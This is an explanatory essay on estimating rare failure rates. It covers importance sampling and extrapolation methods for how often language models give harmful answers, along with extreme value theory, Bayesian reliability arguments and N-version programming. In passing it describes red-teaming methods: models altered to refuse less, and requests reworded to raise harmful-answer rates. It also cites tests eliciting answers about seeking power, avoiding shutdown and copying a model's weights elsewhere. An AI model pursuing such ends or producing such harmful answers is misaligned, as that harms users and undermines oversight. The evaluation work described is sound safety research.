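Language models also suit importance sampling because they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each. The tester can therefore calculate the weight of any answer exactly, if they have access to these probabilities for both the model under test and the model that supplies the draws.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often five small open models give harmful answers to 313 harmful requests. They first generated 10,000 answers to each request by plain sampling and graded them with an automatic judge. The table compares the results with those from a single "greedy" answer, in which the model picks the most likely token at every step.

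| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For importance sampling, they altered each model to refuse less often and used a blend of the altered and original models as q. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the alteration and the blend, then drew 1,000 answers to each request. The weighted estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples across all their experiments. In a second set of tests, on flattery and invented facts in two of the models, weighted sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

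These savings are far smaller than in the machine example, partly because Angell and colleagues could measure them only where plain sampling also works. They excluded every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples, which was 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. This exclusion also biases the comparison. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and if it does, plain sampling estimates its rate at one in 10,000 or more, at least ten times the true rate.

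Some estimates are far too small to check this way. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹². Confirming that the rate is no higher would take about 600 billion answers with plain sampling. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request is zero, which cannot be exactly right because the sampling method gives every possible answer some probability.

Blending in the original model at each token prevents infinite variance but gives little protection against a missed type of failure. If each token is drawn from the original model with probability one half, a 100-token answer can still have a weight as large as 2¹⁰⁰. The earlier hedge avoided this by drawing half of the complete outcomes from p, which keeps every weight at or below 2.

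A second method, logit path extrapolation, also uses a less safe version of the model, but samples from a series of blends between it and the original. In a test on Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original model, so extending the line gave an estimate of the original's rate. The test used only those of 200 harmful requests to which the model had given no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The method predicted which of these would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts as well as plain sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling.

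That result measures how well the method sorts requests, not how accurate its estimated rates are. The straight line is also only an observed pattern. If the original model's rare failures are a kind that the less safe version seldom produces, the line describes the wrong failures, and the estimate can be too low without any sign in the data.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample rare texts without altering the model. They cut a finished text at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They always keep the new version if it scores as more extreme on some measure, and sometimes keep it if it does not. Repeating this many times produces texts that the model would otherwise almost never write. They do this at ten strengths of bias in each direction, then use a technique from computational chemistry to combine the samples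 and remove the bias.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tests biased sampling on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, using one opening sentence and 100-token continuations. It uses two scores, one for how hard the text is to read and one for how probable it is under the model. For each score, it compares about 8 million biased continuations with about 4.1 million from plain sampling. The two methods took similar amounts of computation because each biased step rewrote only half the text on average. According to the paper's lay summary, the biased samples include texts with properties that should occur only once in a hundred trillion texts. Plain sampling would need about 300 trillion texts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

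Nobody can check such a figure directly. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some estimates far out in the tail changed by nearly 100%, so they describe those estimates as probably of the right order of magnitude.

The method works here because readability changes gradually as the text changes, so the search can move towards extreme texts in small steps. If almost all outputs lack a property, Dorman and colleagues say the tester has to construct a smoother substitute score that rises as the output gets closer to failure. No such score is available in the worst-case argument for adaptive search, because every non-failing input gives the same result.

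### One prompt and all prompts

These experiments estimate the probability of a bad answer to a single prompt. The failure rate in deployment is the average of this probability over all the prompts users send. A tester could know the probability exactly for a thousand prompts and still know little about the average.

Take the earlier case of intermittent failures, where a fraction α/r of prompts each produce a failure with probability r. Importance sampling can at best do the work of unlimited repetition, by giving the exact failure probability for every prompt tested. Even then, the tester would need about

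N ≈ ln(1/δ) × r / α

different prompts to have a good chance of including a dangerous one. For α = one in a million and 95% confidence, the required number of prompts depends on how concentrated the failures are.

| Failure probability r on dangerous prompts | Share of prompts that are dangerous | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

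Importance sampling over answers therefore greatly reduces the number of samples needed when failures are spread thinly over many prompts, but it doesn't help when a few prompts always cause them. To rely on this reduction, the tester needs an upper bound on r that holds for every prompt, including untested ones.

Angell and colleagues provide evidence that such a limit would be hard to justify. They asked another language model to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If all 26 wordings were equally common, the average would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original. A tester who examined only the original wording would not have learned the risk from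 the request as a whole, however precise the estimate for that prompt.

To apply importance sampling to prompts as well as answers, the tester would need to know how likely each prompt is in deployment. A company can sample real conversations, but it has no formula for the probability of a particular one, so it cannot calculate the weights exactly. It could instead estimate what share of traffic falls into a dangerous category and test that category more heavily. If one prompt in 10,000 were a harmful request and 0.7% of such requests led to a harmful answer, they would contribute 0.7 failures per million prompts. The company would still have to sample prompts outside the category at their natural frequency to find failures there.

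Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to predict the worst failure probability among unseen prompts. They pooled the 7,725 reworded requests, made predictions from a random 30%, and checked them against the other 70%. The predictions were close, but rewordings of the same request could appear in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it is much weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

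## Extrapolation and prior evidence

Importance sampling requires control over the tests. A tester who has only n ordinary results can make a claim about a tail level below 1/n only by assuming something about outcomes that the tests did not produce. Hydrologists routinely make such assumptions when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

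Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare extremes, supplies a curve for this purpose. Choose a high threshold u, and let p_u be the probability of a loss above it. For a wide range of distributions, if u is high enough, the losses above it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(L > u + y) = p_u (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is a scale in the same units as the loss, and ξ is the shape. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ implies a largest possible loss. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for the loss gives

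VaR_α = u + (σ/ξ) ( (p_u/α)^ξ − 1 ).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 test losses exceed u, so p_u is about 0.01, and the fitted scale is $1,000. The table shows how far the one-in-a-million VaR and CVaR lie above u in this case.

| Shape ξ | VaR above u | CVaR above u |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | $6,000 | $6,400 |
| 0 | $9,200 | $10,200 |
| 0.1 | $15,100 | $17,900 |
| 0.2 | $26,500 | $34,400 |
| 0.3 | $49,500 | $72,100 |
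| 0.5 | $198,000 | $398,000 |

Raising ξ from 0.1 to 0.3 more than triples the VaR, and 10,000 tests are too few to distinguish these shapes. In large samples, the standard error of the estimated shape is (1+ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. If the estimate is 0.2, the standard error here is 0.12, and a 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.04 to 0.44. Even if the tester knew the scale exactly, the VaR would range from $7,900 to $124,000 above u over this interval.

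If the formula holds exactly above u, more data quickly narrow the estimates. With 230,000 tests, about 2,300 losses exceed u, the interval for ξ narrows to between 0.15 and 0.25, and the VaR lies between $19,900 and $36,000 above u. This range is useful and takes less than a tenth of the three million tests that a valid bound requires without assumptions.

But suppose the system has a separate fault that costs $10 million in two cases in a million. The 230,000 tests would miss it 63% of the time, and the fitted curve would then look the same as before, although the true VaR is $10 million. The theorem behind the formula does not rule this out, because it describes what happens as u rises and does not specify how high u must be.

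*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) fitted this distribution to an automatic classifier's toxicity scores for text written by four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, 100 scores from one model exceeded the threshold, and the estimated shape was 0.69 (95% interval 0.24 to 1.00). For a fixed scale σ, the ends of this interval put the score exceeded one time in a million at about 50σ and 52,000σ above the threshold, even though the scores are probabilities and cannot exceed 1.

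With 30,000 prompts per model, the estimated shapes were 0.9 to 1.2, and a goodness-of-fit test rejected the curve for three of the four models. Zhou then converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit. The curve now fitted the worst 1% of scores for all four models, with shapes between −0.18 and 0. The scores' upper limit of 1 had made the tails look heavy.

Passing such a test does not show that the estimated shape is accurate. In the pilot, adding noise to the model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the curve passed the test both times. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models takes at least about 1,570 scores above the threshold from each model.

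### Lower bounds for power-law tails

Novak (2014), in *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails*, studies losses for which P(L > x) is close to cx^(−a) when x is large. The tail index a corresponds to 1/ξ. A second number, b, describes how soon the power law sets in: the relative difference between the true probability and cx^(−a) must shrink at least as fast as x^(−ab). For every method, there is then a distribution on which the relative error is likely to be at least of order

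n^(−b/(1+2b)).

This applies to both the tail index and the loss quantile at a tail level of about n^(−1/(1+2b)). For b = 1 and a million tests, that level is 0.01 and the error is of order 1%. These quantiles lie well within the data, though Novak calls them extreme because their level falls as n grows. With b = 1, the level reaches one in a million only after 10¹⁸ tests.

The two distributions in his proof also show what happens further out. They agree up to the quantile at some tail level q, where the tail index of one changes from a to a + γ. At a smaller tail level α, the logarithms of their quantiles differ by

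γ ln(q/α) / ( a(a+γ) ),

so the error grows only with the logarithm of the distance beyond q. Take b = 1/4, a million tests and P(L > x) = 1/x², for which the one-in-a-million quantile is 1,000. A suitable second distribution has a tail index of 2.126 above a loss of 63, and its quantile is 849. By Novak's inequality, every method misses the quantile of one of these distributions by at least half the gap, or about 75, in at least 19% of campaigns.

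This limit is mild compared with the sample quantile, which does not assume a power law and needs about 96 million tests to come within 10% for the same distribution. The lower bound allows for a method that needs far fewer tests, though it does not prove that any method achieves this accuracy with a million.

However, a certificate needs a stronger assumption than Novak's. His class allows the difference from the power law to be any finite multiple of x^(−ab), and the multiple may vary between distributions. The class therefore still includes a system with an added fault that causes a loss of 10,000 in two cases in a million, and a million tests would miss that fault 14% of the time. Hall and Welsh, whose 1984 result Novak extends, fixed a ceiling on the multiple and confined the parameter a to a known interval. A low enough ceiling excludes the fault, but the tester has to know the ceiling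 in advance.

### Forecasts for language models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from elicitation probabilities, which are more informative than pass-or-fail results. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that the model's answer shows a given behaviour, such as revealing how to make a dangerous chemical. Their method has four steps.

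1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

A straight line on this plot means an exponential tail (ξ = 0), so the method assumes the tail's shape instead of estimating it. This avoids the instability shown in the table of shapes. Jones and colleagues call it the Gumbel-tail method because the maximum of many draws from such a tail follows a Gumbel distribution. They motivate the assumption by analogy with how a model's training error falls as computation increases, but do not claim to prove it.

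On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, so the factor is 2/3. The forecast elicitation probability is 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst in a million. If the second measurement were 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for the worst in a million would be 1.2%.

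Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which they could compute directly from the model's token probabilities. They also wrote about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's instructions to a model) and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output for up to 500,000 queries. The table gives the average errors, in powers of ten, for their forecasts and for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

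| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Simpler method's error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.1 |

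An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

In these tests, the deployment set was at most about a thousand times larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues expect forecasting for billions of queries to require only slightly more extrapolation on their plot, but they have no data at that scale. They also used the same kinds of query in both sets and gave no margins of error for individual forecasts.

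Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts from WildChat that were labeled toxic. They measured the probability that an answer begins with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven language models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

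In their analysis, the forecast can be too high or too low. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes it too high. If the tail curves away from a straight line, the direction of the error depends on the direction of the curve. If deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set, the forecast tends to be too low. When scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no method that uses only the common prompts can correct this last error.

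Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. But the training relies on rare inputs in its own data, so it gives no assurance about kinds of input missing from that data.

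Jones and colleagues report average errors over particular questions and models. These don't guarantee a bound for every distribution in a class, so none of the forecasts is a certificate. A tester could add a margin equal to the largest underestimate among the 19 questions about dangerous substances. If a twentieth question were a random draw from the same population, this margin would be large enough with probability 19/20. But every model's forecast was too low on toxic prompts, which makes it hard to treat a new behaviour as such a draw.

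### Belief before testing

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing it, for example from its design or from similar systems. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate, and combine it with the test results to give a posterior.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system never fails, and spreads the other 10% evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1. A system whose rate comes from the even spread passes 1,000 tests with probability 1/1,001. After 1,000 clean tests, the posterior probability that the rate is below one in a million is therefore about

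0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1/1,001) = 99.99%.

This takes 3,000 times fewer tests than the clean-test bound because the even spread gives a probability of only one in 10,000 to failure rates between one in a million and one in a thousand. Systems in that range are too unreliable but would often pass 1,000 tests. If the assessor instead puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate of one in 100,000, the posterior after 1,000 clean tests is 90.1%.

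An assessor might assume only that the failure rate is at most α with probability θ. One prior consistent with this assumption puts probability θ on a rate of exactly α and the rest on a rate just above it. Systems with either rate pass every test almost equally often, so the posterior probability that the rate is at most α stays at θ after any number of clean tests.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

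Some reliability researchers have built a method called conservative Bayesian inference on this worst-case reasoning. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the method finds, among all priors consistent with them, the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³.

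For clean tests to raise confidence, the assessor needs a belief about some rate g that is strictly below α. If the rate is at most g with probability θ, the worst prior puts θ on g and the rest just above α. A posterior confidence of 95% then requires

n ≥ ln( 19(1−θ)/θ ) / (α − g)

clean tests. The table gives this number for α = one in a million.

| Prior confidence θ | g = α/2 | g = α/10 | g = 0 (never fails) |
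|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 million | 3.3 million | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 3.1 million | 1.7 million | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 1.5 million | 830,000 | 750,000 |
| 94% | 390,000 | 210,000 | 190,000 |

An assessor with the same 90% belief that the system never fails needs 750,000 tests here, compared with the 1,000 that seemed to be needed with an even spread. Prior confidence reduces the logarithm in the formula but not the factor 1/α. To reduce the number of tests more than about tenfold, an assessor must already be almost 95% sure.

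*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a version that also uses a lower limit on the failure rate. Without this limit, the worst prior could put all of θ on a rate of zero, and a single failure would then reduce the posterior confidence to zero.

Defenders of the method argue that assessors can often justify a partial prior but rarely a complete one. They add that a posterior, unlike a classical confidence level, gives a probability for the failure rate itself and uses evidence from before the tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that, for self-driving cars, relatively high prior confidence could make the required mileage feasible.

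The savings are larger for weaker claims. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that researchers have also applied the method to the expected failure rate, the probability that the next use fails. Suppose engineers have a mathematical proof that a program is correct and are 99% sure the proof is sound. If it is unsound, they know nothing about the true failure rate, as Littlewood points out. The worst prior then puts the remaining 1% on a rate of about 1/n, and after n clean tests the next use fails with probability at most 0.0037/n. Only 3,700 clean tests bring this down to one in a million. But over a billion uses, the same claim is compatible with a 0.4% chance of about 270,000 failures.

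Another weaker claim covers only a limited period of use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers deploy a vehicle in stages and use each stage's record to justify the next. Early stages are short, so they expose few people to a bad system. If the prior probability that the system never fails is 90%, then after n uses without a failure, the probability that the next n uses are also without a failure is at least 97%, whatever the rest of the prior is. For the next 10n uses, it is at least 93%.

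All these results depend on θ, which comes from expert judgement. Littlewood observes that recent civil aircraft have been as safe in service as engineers claimed in advance, but that equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket. He also cites a study in which physicists tended to be overconfident, both individually and as a community. If the true chance that a system never fails is 70% and the assessor claims 90%, the 750,000 clean tests in the table give a worst-case posterior of 83%, not the 95% the assessor would calculate.

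### Redundant safeguards

Engineers can also combine several safeguards and calculate their joint failure rate instead of measuring it. As with Butler and Finelli's three voting programs, the result depends on whether the failures are independent. Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand cases fail together once in a million if their failures are independent, but could fail together as often as once in a thousand if they are not.

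Even if the safeguards fail independently, a million joint trials produce only one joint failure on average, and certifying a joint rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes three million trials with no joint failures. Strong dependence is easier to detect. If the joint rate is 100 times higher than independence predicts, 30,000 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one joint failure. The tester could also examine only the cases in which the first safeguard fails, and check that the second catches all of about 3,000 of them. Collecting those cases would still take three million trials, because the first safeguard fails only once per thousand.

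*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports the best-known test of independence, a 1980s experiment that Butler and Finelli cite. Knight and Leveson examined N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on each output. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification but worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

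Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on each of two inputs. The table shows selected pairs of versions, one from each university.

| Versions | Failures of each in a million tests | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures observed |
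|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2.2 | 325 |
| 7 and 14 | 71 and 1,368 | 0.1 | 71 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Version 20 failed every time version 8 did, so it would have caught none of version 8's failures. Each version fails on fewer than one in a thousand inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together on fewer than one in a million. Versions 6 and 22, in contrast, failed almost as if they were independent.

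Some of the shared failures came from shared mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. Littlewood describes a subtler cause, from a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so versions can fail together even if their authors work completely independently. Let d(x) be the fraction of possible versions that fail on input x. Two independently written versions both fail on x with probability d(x)², and the average of this over all inputs is

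(average of d)² + variance of d.

If 1% of inputs are hard, 10% of versions fail on each hard input, and no version fails on the rest, then the average version fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as independence predicts.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result concerns one application, and their programs had at most about 1,000 lines. They conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Some proponents of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accuse them of misdescribing it. According to Littlewood, experiments consistently show that multiple versions improve reliability, but it is hard to know by how much in a particular case.

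Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with multiple versions of a program, now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Making versions cheaper does not reduce the number of joint trials needed to certify a joint failure rate. Versions written by the same language model may also share more mistakes than those written by the 27 students, who had different teachers and experience.
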